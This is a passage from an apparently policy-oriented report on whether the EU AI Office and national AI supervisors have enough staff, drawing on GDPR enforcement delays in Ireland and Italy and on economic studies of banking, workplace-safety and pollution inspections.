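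The arrangement has a clear advantage for chatbots. The same people can question OpenAI about its model and examine the product, and OpenAI does not have to explain the product to 27 countries. The Commission already supervises ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the AI Office and the team responsible for that law connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

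But the new systems require different skills. Someone who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks may know little about testing whether a hiring tool treats women fairly or a chatbot manipulates children. From December 2027 the office will have to check high-risk systems too, so it can't simply give the extra work to the safety unit.

In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and an EU-level sandbox, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The 38 people announced in July 2026 may be part of that plan. If so, the office received about 70% of the planned posts along with its new tasks. If the 38 were meant only for models, the office may have received few or no posts to supervise the systems transferred to it.

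### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute has many more people to test models than the EU's AI Office but, unlike the Office, it has no law to enforce and cannot fine anyone. The staff and money figures below come from Pisonero Hernández and Transformer. The British staff figures are about a year older than the European ones.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
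|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 | About 250 |
| People who test or study models | Over 40 in the AI safety unit, not all technical | About 90 technical staff |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Power to fine | Yes | No |
| Access to models | The Commission can demand it | Companies agree to it |

Britain could hire faster because it set up the institute outside much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. The EU could copy some of this. Higher pay for a few dozen specialists would cost very little compared with the fines at stake, though it would require an exception to the EU's rigid pay scales.

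The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also tests models by agreement with companies and cannot fine them. Its predecessor recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as head of AI safety within months, while the equivalent post in Brussels stayed empty.

Enforcement in the US has to come from other agencies. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, subpoenaed both companies for records on AI safety incidents. The general law that the FTC works under has no exemption for models still in testing, so in this case it may be easier to use than Europe's AI-specific law.

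The power to fine may not get a supervisor better access. A company may show more to a team that offers free expert testing than to one that could use the results against it. The EU's experience before August 2026 was mixed. Regnier told reporters, in a briefing covered by KFGO, that OpenAI had offered the Commission access in May to a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, but that talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not reached that stage. He also said that from August the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

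When access was voluntary, it depended on the company, and the office could do little but wait. The office can now demand access, which gives it an advantage over the British institute, but only if it has enough skilled people to use that access.

### Is a small unit enough?

There is a reasonable case that the AI Office can supervise the most advanced models. The Act makes companies test their own models and document the results, so the office mainly has to check their work. It can also concentrate on the few companies whose models are the most dangerous. Dividing 36 people equally among 30 providers would give each provider 1.2 people, but assigning them all to five leading companies would give each about seven, and seven good specialists can learn a great deal about one company.

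Staffing looks even less adequate if the office wants to test models itself. If a serious evaluation takes eight people three months, or about 3,200 hours, a unit of 36 could complete 18 a year, provided it did no other work, such as reading replies to information requests or preparing fines. Five companies that each release four important models a year would produce 20 models to evaluate.

The testers' skill matters as much as the time they have. A model can do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them, or because the tester gave it poor instructions and tools. The company that built the model has far more engineers than the AI Office who know how to make it perform at its best. A less skilled team at the office could run the same test, get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

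A second open letter, from three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, focuses on this problem. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. They also want the Commission to use the full range of its powers, up to removal from the market and fines.

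The critics have the better argument about verification. A unit of about 40 people can probably read the leading companies' documents, notice gaps and run one or two major investigations at a time. It can't routinely repeat the companies' tests, so for most models the office will have to take much of what the companies report on trust. The additional 38 people would help if they include experienced evaluators, but under the present pay and hiring rules, many probably won't have that experience.

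Politics, as well as staffing, limits what the office does. It is part of the Commission, so a decision to take a leading American model off the market would ultimately be political. Large EU fines on US technology companies have already irritated President Trump. The New York Times reported in September that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

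## What did enforcement of the GDPR show about stretched regulators?

Since the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, small public authorities have policed large technology companies in the EU. These data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Like the AI Act, the GDPR relies on national governments to give regulators enough money and staff. Most of the data protection authorities say they never got enough, and the shortage slowed them down. But the biggest cases also stalled because authorities disagreed about the law and companies went to court, and more staff would have only partly solved those problems.

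### How the one-stop shop works

A company that handles personal data in several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU base. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop. The main base is typically where the company has its central administration or makes its key decisions about data, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

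Suppose someone in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, has its EU base in Dublin, so the Austrian authority forwards the complaint to the Irish authority. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority doesn't accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Irish authority has to follow the Board's decision in its own final decision.

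Google, TikTok, LinkedIn, Microsoft and X also have their EU bases in Ireland, and Amazon has its in Luxembourg. The one-stop shop therefore put much of the internet industry under the authorities of two countries with about six million people between them. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but Ireland's has had many more of the large cases. By the end of 2025, Ireland's authority had been the lead authority for 1,927 complaints, two thirds of which came through another country's authority. National authorities imposed €1.15 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, and Ireland imposed €531 million of that, or 46%.

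The arrangement spares companies 27 parallel investigations and makes one authority clearly responsible for each case. But a complainant in Vienna has to wait for the regulator in Dublin, however well staffed the Austrian authority is.

### A complaint from May 2018

On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on behalf of an Austrian and a Belgian user. Meta had previously relied on users' consent to process their data for personalised advertising, but it had just changed its terms of service. It now argued that anyone who clicked "I accept" had entered a contract, and that personalised advertising was part of the service. The complainants called this forced consent, because anyone who refused the terms lost access.

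| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | noyb lodges the complaints |
| October 2021 | Ireland sends its draft decision on Facebook to the other authorities |
| 5 December 2022 | The Board decides that Meta can't rely on a contract and orders higher fines |
| 31 December 2022 | Ireland adopts its final decisions, which it announces in January 2023 |
| 27 October 2023 | The Board orders a ban on Meta's replacement legal basis as well |
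| 29 January 2025 | The EU General Court dismisses a case that Ireland had brought against the Board |
| 10 February 2026 | The EU Court of Justice rules, in a WhatsApp case, that companies can challenge the Board's decisions |

In its draft, the Irish authority found that Meta had not clearly told users which legal basis it relied on, but accepted the contract argument in principle. Ten of the 47 other authorities objected to parts of the draft, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. The Board sided with them on the contract argument. The final fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and Meta got three months to comply.

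The Facebook case took 55 months from complaint to decision. Most of that time went on the investigation in Dublin, and about 40 months had passed before any other authority saw a draft. The disagreement between authorities therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the delay.

The decision did not end the practice either, because Meta switched to another legal basis, "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its interests outweigh the user's. According to Whitaker, Norway's authority urged Ireland to impose a temporary ban. The EU Court of Justice had meanwhile ruled in a German case about Facebook, and IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* said the ruling called into question whether platforms can personalise advertising without consent. The Board then told Ireland to ban Meta from using either basis, and Ireland gave the company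 a week to comply. This was five years and five months after the complaint.

Two sets of lawsuits followed. The Irish authority sued the Board, which had ordered it to investigate how Meta used sensitive data, such as information about health or political views. It argued that the Board can't order an independent authority to carry out an "open-ended and speculative investigation". The EU General Court disagreed in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), and held that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation as well as its conclusions. noyb presented the judgment as proof that the Irish authority had unlawfully refused to investigate. At the very least, a regulator with a heavy workload had spent two years in court against its fellow regulators over whether it had to investigate further.

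Meta lodged its own action against the Board on 9 March 2023, listed in the Publications Office of the EU's *Kawża T-128/23*. Such actions then waited for a ruling on whether companies could bring them at all. In February 2026, nearly eight years after the complaint, the EU Court of Justice ruled that they could. According to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026), the ruling could allow similar appeals by Meta and TikTok to proceed.

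### What the authorities lacked

The broadest evidence on resources comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023 (Riehle 2024, *GDPR in Practice*). Most authorities faced many complaints, a growing workload and a lack of money and staff, according to the agency's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. In surveys the Board published in 2021 and 2022, most authorities also said they had too few staff.

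Nearly every public body says it needs more money, so these answers need outside evidence to support them. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) provides little, because it drew on the Board's contribution and the Agency's interviews, which both relied on the same authorities' accounts of themselves.

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, found that 98% of the 164 major cases sent to Ireland were still unresolved, and that only about one in ten people working at Europe's data protection authorities was a technology specialist. The small share of specialists is a warning for AI supervision, because many of the companies these authorities supervise make software.

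noyb calculated that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. The figure sounds damning but is hard to interpret. In Ireland, 42% of complaints in 2025 were about requests for access to personal data, and someone who wants a copy of their file may be satisfied when the company finally sends it. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that Ireland concluded that year, it reported amicable resolutions in 163. The complainant gets a quick result this way, but a company that ignores requests until the regulator calls has lost nothing by waiting.

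Ireland's authority has grown fast since then. It had 196 staff at the start of 2023, after a year in which 45 people joined and 45 left. It had 213 staff a year later, 251 at the start of 2025 and 295 at the start of 2026. Its funding in 2025 was €29.12 million, about €1 million more than in 2024.

The workload grew faster. In 2025 the authority received 16,160 new cases (including requests for advice as well as complaints), 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. It reported that many complainants had used AI, which added to the amount and complexity of their paperwork. Supervisors under the AI Act should expect the same, especially offices as small as the planned German complaints office, with its 5.8 posts. An applicant can now use AI to write a ten-page complaint about a hiring tool in a minute, but an official still has to read it and decide whether there are grounds to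 pursue it.

### Was money the bottleneck?

The best evidence that the Irish authority was stretched comes from a small case. In November 2018 Maynooth University told the authority about a breach of some employees' email accounts. The authority issued its decision six years later and fined the university a total of €40,000. The university then reported on its new security measures within about two months, and the authority closed the matter in April 2025. A dispute with a tech giant can't explain the delay, so either the authority had too few people or it had put them on other cases.

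More staff also seem to have helped with routine work. In 2025 the authority's staff grew by 18%, and the number of cross-border complaints it concluded rose by 43%. But it received 315 new cross-border complaints as lead authority, so the backlog grew by about 100.

Large cases were different. The Council for Civil Liberties found in 2021 that Spain's authority had a smaller budget than Ireland's but produced ten times as many draft decisions. Spain's cases were probably simpler on average, because few of the largest platforms have their EU base there. Even so, funding does not easily explain a gap that large.

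Annual fines don't follow staff numbers either. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in a single case in 2023, according to Echo Live's *Meta gets short stay over DPC data transfer to US decision*. Its fines totalled €652 million in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*, and €531 million in 2025. But each year's total depends on one or two cases, and the authority opened most of those inquiries when it was much smaller. The time it takes to finish recent inquiries, such as the one it opened in April 2025 into X's use of people's data to train AI models, will be a fairer test of whether more staff help.

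The Irish record suggests that a shortage of money was one of several constraints. It mattered most for the large number of ordinary complaints and probably lengthened the investigations, but it explains much less of what happened after the regulator had drafted a decision.

### Different procedures

Data protection authorities all apply the GDPR, but each follows its own country's administrative law. They therefore disagreed about when a complaint was admissible, whether the complainant could see the file and whether an amicable settlement ended a case. An authority could spend weeks on such questions before anyone discussed what the company had done.

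The law firm Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* blames decentralised enforcement for systematic failings in cross-border cases, with delays and inconsistent national standards. In October 2022, the European Data Protection Board sent the Commission a list of procedural differences that it wanted the law to remove. Extra staff can help an authority deal with these differences, but removing them requires legislation.

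### Years in court

Ireland's authority can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and been paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent. The table shows how long some of the largest cases have taken.

| Case | Began | Irish decision | Fine | Latest known stage |
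|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | 2021 | €225 million | Back at the EU General Court since February 2026 |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million | High Court settled preliminary questions in April 2026 |
| Meta, password storage | April 2019 | September 2024 | €91 million | Appeal pending in October 2025 |
| TikTok, transfers to China | 2021 | April 2025 | €530 million | High Court upheld the breaches in 2026 |
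| Google, location data | 2020 | September 2026 | €403 million | Not yet payable |
| Meta, access to personal data | July 2018 | Draft in October 2025 | Up to €430 million | Meta lost a court challenge in May 2026 |

The WhatsApp case has spent longer in court than with the regulators. The Irish authority took two years to write a draft, and the dispute with other authorities took less than a year. WhatsApp then sued the Board, and the EU courts spent more than four years deciding whether it could. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could and sent the case back to the lower court, which had not yet examined whether WhatsApp broke the law.

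Irish judges also had to work out what an appeal against a GDPR fine involves. Meta and related companies had nine statutory appeals pending in October 2025, each with a parallel judicial review, according to the Irish High Court's *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (2025). The High Court did not settle how closely it should re-examine the regulator's decision, or whether companies could bring new evidence, until LinkedIn's case in 2026. Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision* reports that one type of appeal covers only the fine, not the finding of a breach, and that the court can admit new evidence.

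Companies gain from delay even if they eventually lose. Meta asked the High Court to pause its appeal against fines of €265 million until the EU courts had decided the WhatsApp case, and the court agreed. The regulator had to go to the Court of Appeal to restart the case, according to The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules* (2025).

A court can also suspend an order during an appeal, which matters more to users than an unpaid fine. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission told TikTok to handle European users' data lawfully within six months or stop transferring it to China. TikTok argued that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November the High Court suspended the orders on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The court later upheld the commission's findings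 that TikTok had broken the law, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision*. But in late June 2026 The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* reported that the commission was reconsidering the ban itself after that ruling.

More lawyers would help a regulator handle this many lawsuits, but they can't make the courts faster. A regulator short of money may also settle for less to avoid the cost of a long appeal. The fine against TikTok alone equals about 18 years of the Irish authority's budget, so the company could spend far more on the case than the authority and still save money if it won.

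### Priorities and political will

Critics have long suspected that Ireland was lenient with companies that employ many people there and pay a lot of tax, and the early cases give this suspicion some support. In its draft decision on Facebook, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. After the Board's decision, the final fine was €210 million. The Board also made Ireland raise the WhatsApp fine, and Ireland had proposed no fine in the case that ended with one of €1.2 billion. Doubling the authority's staff would have produced these drafts sooner but would not have changed them if its views had stayed the same.

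The later record looks better. In 2025 other authorities agreed with Ireland's decision on TikTok, so the Board didn't have to step in. In September 2026 Ireland fined Google €403 million for using location data unlawfully and unfairly through three of its features, after an inquiry the Irish authority opened on its own initiative (Data Protection Commission (2026)). The fine still came late, since the underlying complaints dated back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

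Staffing and pressure from the Board both increased in the same years, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed to this change. The explanations overlap because the government's willingness to pay for more staff was a political choice.

The Irish authority has a reasonable defence on several points. It argues that the Meta case was a real disagreement about the law. In its view, Facebook and Instagram are personalised services that include personalised advertising as a central part of the bargain users accept. It also points out that the Board rejected many of the other authorities' objections. The Board did reject Ireland's reading, but only ten authorities had objected, so the reading was not absurd.

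The authority also points out that by the end of 2025 it had concluded 79% of the cross-border complaints for which it was the lead. It sometimes gets results without a formal decision. After a broadcast in September 2025 alleged that a company was selling the precise locations of Irish people's phones, the authority identified the company and got it to suspend the processing voluntarily by the end of the year.

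The DPC's strongest defence is probably its record in court. The High Court rejected every ground of Meta's challenge to the draft decision on access to personal data (The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026)). A regulator that expects to spend years defending a decision has good reason to give the company a full hearing first. But that case began with a single complaint in July 2018, according to PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge to €360-430m DPC fine*, and careful procedure can hardly justify taking more than seven years to reach a draft decision.

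### Italy acts quickly

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, showed how fast a regulator can move when it acts alone. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

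The Garante used an emergency order, which didn't require a large investigation. It also didn't need Ireland's consent, because OpenAI had no EU base at the time and so the GDPR's one-stop shop didn't apply. The Irish authority has been the lead regulator since OpenAI set up its European base in Dublin in 2024.

The full case went much less well. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, 21 months after the block. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in 2026. But the emergency order had already changed the product, so users kept most of the benefit. For a supervisor with few staff, a quick and narrow order may do more good than a large fine, especially if the company wants to stay in the market.

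In November 2026 the Garante tried again with a much larger company, ordering Meta to pay €805 million and change a Facebook feature within 60 days because it had accessed photos and videos on Android phones without users' consent, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos*. Italy could probably act without Ireland because separate EU rules on access to people's devices fall outside the one-stop shop. Meta reportedly plans to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Italy orders Meta to pay $887M for not obtaining specific consent*), so this fine may also take years to collect.

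### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has now tried to fix the procedure with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which sets common rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but it applies from 2 April 2027 and covers only investigations opened after that date, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The oldest and largest cases will therefore continue under the old rules.

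An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months. The lead authority can add up to 12 months in complex cases, and simple cases have a limit of 12 months. Ireland took 40 months to produce its Facebook draft, which would have exceeded even the longest limit by more than a year.

The regulation also makes authorities use the same criteria to decide whether a complaint is admissible (Pingen, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, 2026). A new early resolution mechanism should help them settle complaints sooner (MLex, *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law*, 2025). If a revised draft decision raises new points, the complainant gets three to six weeks to comment.

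These changes address the procedural differences, and the deadlines will make slow authorities easier to spot. But the regulation doesn't provide more staff. An authority that already has a backlog can meet the deadlines by hiring people, moving staff from other work, investigating less thoroughly or settling more cases. Governments have to pay for new hires, so the other options are more likely in countries that keep budgets tight. The regulation also doesn't reduce the years that cases spend in court afterwards.

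The Commission proposed the regulation in 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal in June 2025. The rules will start to apply almost nine years after the GDPR did.

### What the AI Act does differently

The AI Act has no one-stop shop for most AI systems, so it avoids the GDPR's best-known fault.

| | GDPR | AI Act: most AI systems | AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the lead | Authority where the company has its EU base | Authority of any country where the system is on the market | AI Office |
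| Who settles disputes between authorities | European Data Protection Board | European Commission | No need, as there is one enforcer |
| Who pays | National governments | National governments | EU budget |
| Where companies appeal | National courts, and EU courts against the Board | National courts, and EU courts against the Commission | EU courts |

A slow or friendly authority in one country can't hold up enforcement in the others. If a company based in Dublin sells a hiring tool in Italy, the Italian authority can act without waiting for Ireland, and the other countries must follow unless one of them objects in time.

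The weakness of this design is that no authority has to act first. Under the GDPR, it was at least clear that Ireland was responsible for Meta. Under the AI Act, a small authority can reasonably hope that a larger one will examine a tool sold in 20 countries, but the larger one may have other priorities. Several authorities could also examine the same tool, which would waste scarce specialists' time. The AI board of member states can suggest who takes which case but can't require it.

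The AI board also can't overrule a national authority the way the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland's. This matters more for AI that only one country uses than for products, where other countries can act themselves. If a national authority ignores a flawed system in its own country's welfare offices, authorities in other countries have no reason to get involved. The Data Protection Board can't step in either, because it has no role in enforcing the AI Act, as Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament. The Data Protection Board and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

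For general-purpose models, the Act makes enforcement depend on a single European body instead of a single national regulator. The AI Office doesn't depend on a government that wants to keep OpenAI's local jobs, and no other authority can send its draft decisions back. Companies that appeal its fines go straight to the EU courts, which should avoid the parallel Irish and European cases that delayed the WhatsApp fine. But if the AI Office is slow, nobody else can enforce these rules. Its safety unit has about 40 people, while Ireland's data protection authority, which has 295 for all its work, needed about six years for the Google case.

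The GDPR, in almost the same words as the AI Act, requires governments to give authorities the human, technical and financial resources they need, without naming a figure. That duty had applied for at least four years when the Fundamental Rights Agency did its interviews, and most authorities were still short of staff. Article 70 of the AI Act is more specific about expertise and makes governments report on resources, but it's hard to see why requiring "adequate" resources would work better than requiring "necessary" ones.

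The AI Act repeats another fault of the GDPR by leaving much of the investigation procedure to national law. Two authorities examining the same hiring tool together may therefore have different rules on evidence, confidentiality and the company's right to be heard. The EU could write common rules before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, but it needed more than two years to agree on them for the GDPR.

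The AI Act gives complainants weaker rights than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, people can sue an authority that ignores their complaint, and noyb has used such rights to keep cases moving. The AI Act only obliges authorities to take complaints into account. This will save supervisors work and lawsuits, but it also removes one of the pressures that made the Irish authority act, so an understaffed AI supervisor will find it easier to ignore a difficult complaint.

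## Does more staff lead to better compliance?

Ireland's data protection authority closed more complaints as it gained staff, but that doesn't show that companies broke the law less often. Better evidence comes from older kinds of supervision, where economists have compared firms that got more attention from inspectors with similar firms that got less. Most studies find that supervision improves behaviour, but their estimates of how much an extra inspector adds differ. The studies also deal with risky loans, injuries and polluted water, which are easier to measure than bias in a hiring tool.

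### A company that weighs only money

The usual starting point is a theory that the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler developed in articles of 1968 and 1970. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, apply it to paper mills. In their version, a mill exceeds its pollution limit when it gains more from doing so than it expects to lose in penalties. A company that weighs only money therefore complies if:

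C < p × F

Here C is the yearly cost of compliance, p is the chance that the authority catches a breach that year, and F is the fine. An agency's staff matter because they affect p:

p = (H / h) / N × d

H is the agency's inspection hours per year, h is the hours one examination takes, N is the number of systems the agency supervises, and d is the chance that an examination finds a breach if there is one.

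Germany's Federal Network Agency would have 28,480 hours a year for market surveillance. Suppose its staff spend all of them on examinations of 500 hours each, and companies sell 5,000 systems that fall to the agency. Suppose also that an examination finds 60% of breaches and that the fine is always €15 million. Only the 28,480 hours come from an official estimate. The agency could examine 57 systems a year, and a company in breach would have about a 0.7% chance of a fine. Its expected penalty would be:

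(28,480 / 500) / 5,000 × 0.60 × €15,000,000 ≈ €102,500 a year

| Change to the example | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|
| No change | €102,500 |
| Twice as many staff | €205,000 |
| Examinations find 90% of breaches | €154,000 |
| Each examination takes 800 hours | €64,000 |
| The fine is €1 million | €6,800 |

Doubling the staff doubles the expected penalty from €102,500 to €205,000 a year, which changes the behaviour only of companies whose compliance costs lie between those amounts. Companies with lower costs already comply, and those with higher costs still gain by breaking the rules. If proper testing and documentation cost €300,000 a year, the agency would need about 52 market surveillance posts, instead of 17.8, for a purely selfish company to comply.

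Training examiners can raise the expected penalty as much as hiring more of them. If examiners learn to find 90% of breaches instead of 60%, the expected penalty rises as much as it would with 50% more staff.

In the model, a government could also spend less on inspectors by raising the fine, which costs almost nothing. The AI Act leaves little room for this because, for most breaches, only companies with very large turnovers can be fined more than €15 million.

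### What the model leaves out

Many companies obey the rules even when breaking them would be profitable. The 217 paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's data exceeded their emission limits 423 times in nine years, and the authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000. That is about $2,700 per violation, which should do little to deter a large mill. Yet 118 of the mills never exceeded their limits, and average emissions were about a third of what the permits allowed.

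Some managers probably obey the law because it is the law. Others worry about bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator, both of which Shimshack and Ward include among the possible consequences of a violation. For a company that sells hiring software, losing its largest customers after a public finding of discrimination could cost more than the fine. The authority can also take the product off the market, a penalty not included in the example.

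Inspectors also don't usually choose companies at random. If the Network Agency devoted half of its examinations to the riskiest 500 systems, without hiring more inspectors, the expected penalty for a breach would rise to about €513,000 for those systems and fall to €57,000 for the rest. A company that expects to be in the risky group would then have a strong reason to comply.

The example also assumes that companies know the odds and pay their fines promptly. In practice they have to guess the odds, mostly from what has happened to other companies. Ireland has collected little of the money it is owed in GDPR fines, so a company might reasonably give a €15 million fine much less weight.

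### Two supervisors for 500 banks

In September 1983 an American banking agency moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. The office supervised savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Most who stayed were clerks or junior assistants, and only two supervisors still worked in the field. They had almost 500 thrifts in five states to supervise.

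*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used this accident to measure what supervision does. This is usually difficult because risky banks attract more supervisors, which can make supervision look useless or even harmful. Here the supervisors left because they didn't want to move, regardless of what the thrifts were doing. The paper compared thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules, both before and after the move.

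By the end of 1985, the unsupervised thrifts had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than other thrifts had. They also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look healthier. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, which suggests that the local oil economy was not the cause.

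Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk led to roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or about $146 million for each employee who left. They call their method for counting the failures naive, but even a tenth of the estimated cost would have paid for many supervisors.

In early 1986, the other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. The thrifts stopped adding extra risk when the borrowed staff arrived, even though the newcomers knew nothing about the individual institutions. This makes it more likely that the staff shortage had caused the extra risk-taking. The final version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, reports the same main effects.

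The supervisors' skills mattered as well as their number. A separate group of examiners, most of whom did not leave so suddenly, checked the thrifts' books for breaches of technical rules. They had no authority to judge what a loan was worth or to demand corrections. The supervisors who left did judge loans, and could press a thrift's board to change course. The examiners' checks continued but did not stop the risk-taking, although the number of examinations also fell by 28%, and many were cut to less than a day.

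In the worked example, the Network Agency has about 280 AI systems for each post in market surveillance, slightly more than the 250 thrifts that each of the two supervisors was responsible for. The comparison is rough because a thrift needs more regular attention than most AI systems. Supervision of the thrifts also almost stopped, so the case is poor evidence of what happens when an agency grows from 18 people to 36.

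### More attention for large banks

Smaller differences in supervision seem to matter too. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into twelve districts, and supervisors in each one spend extra time on its largest banks. A bank among the top five in its district therefore gets 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another district, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

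Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention had 15% to 25% lower ratios of non-performing loans. The study links 20% more supervisory hours to a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The benefit was greater in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

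The closely supervised banks did not grow more slowly or make less profit, so close supervision doesn't have to hold companies back. This matters in Germany, which plans to judge AI supervisors partly on innovation. But the study didn't test whether supervision delays new products.

Because banks weren't randomly assigned to districts, the leading bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the data don't capture. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully measure local competition or the quality of supervision. They and Kandrac and Schlusche also worked for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and so has an interest in the finding that supervision works. Still, Hirtle and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that banks took more risk after nearby supervisory offices closed.

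### Safety inspections and pollution fines

Random inspections provide cleaner evidence. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a wide margin of error of about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove firms out of business.

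A much larger federal trial had a less clear result. Between 2001 and 2010, the US safety regulator chose by lottery which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect, and the same three researchers later analysed 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the foundation that funded the work, focuses on serious injuries, the outcome the researchers had specified in advance. Inspections reduced these injuries by about 4% over roughly four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

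*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9% rather than 4%. The longer period probably accounts for some of the difference. The 4% figure is also conservative because it doesn't adjust for the quarter of unchosen workplaces that were inspected in the following three years anyway. I would still put more weight on the 4% figure, because the researchers committed to that test before they saw the result.

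Inspections are good value even at the lower figure. Each cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury avoided. AI supervisors will get fewer inspections for their money, because a 500-hour examination by staff in the highest German civil service grade would cost about €34,000.

Fines can change the behaviour of companies that weren't fined. Shimshack and Ward followed the paper mills month by month and found that in the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, though the effect on them more than halved in the second year, to about 27%.

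Additional inspections also reduced violations, but by much less than additional fines. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal warnings or administrative orders. This suggests that an AI authority may benefit more from a lawyer who can take a case through to a fine than from another inspector whose cases go unfinished. The Network Agency's plan includes 1.7 posts for work on fines.

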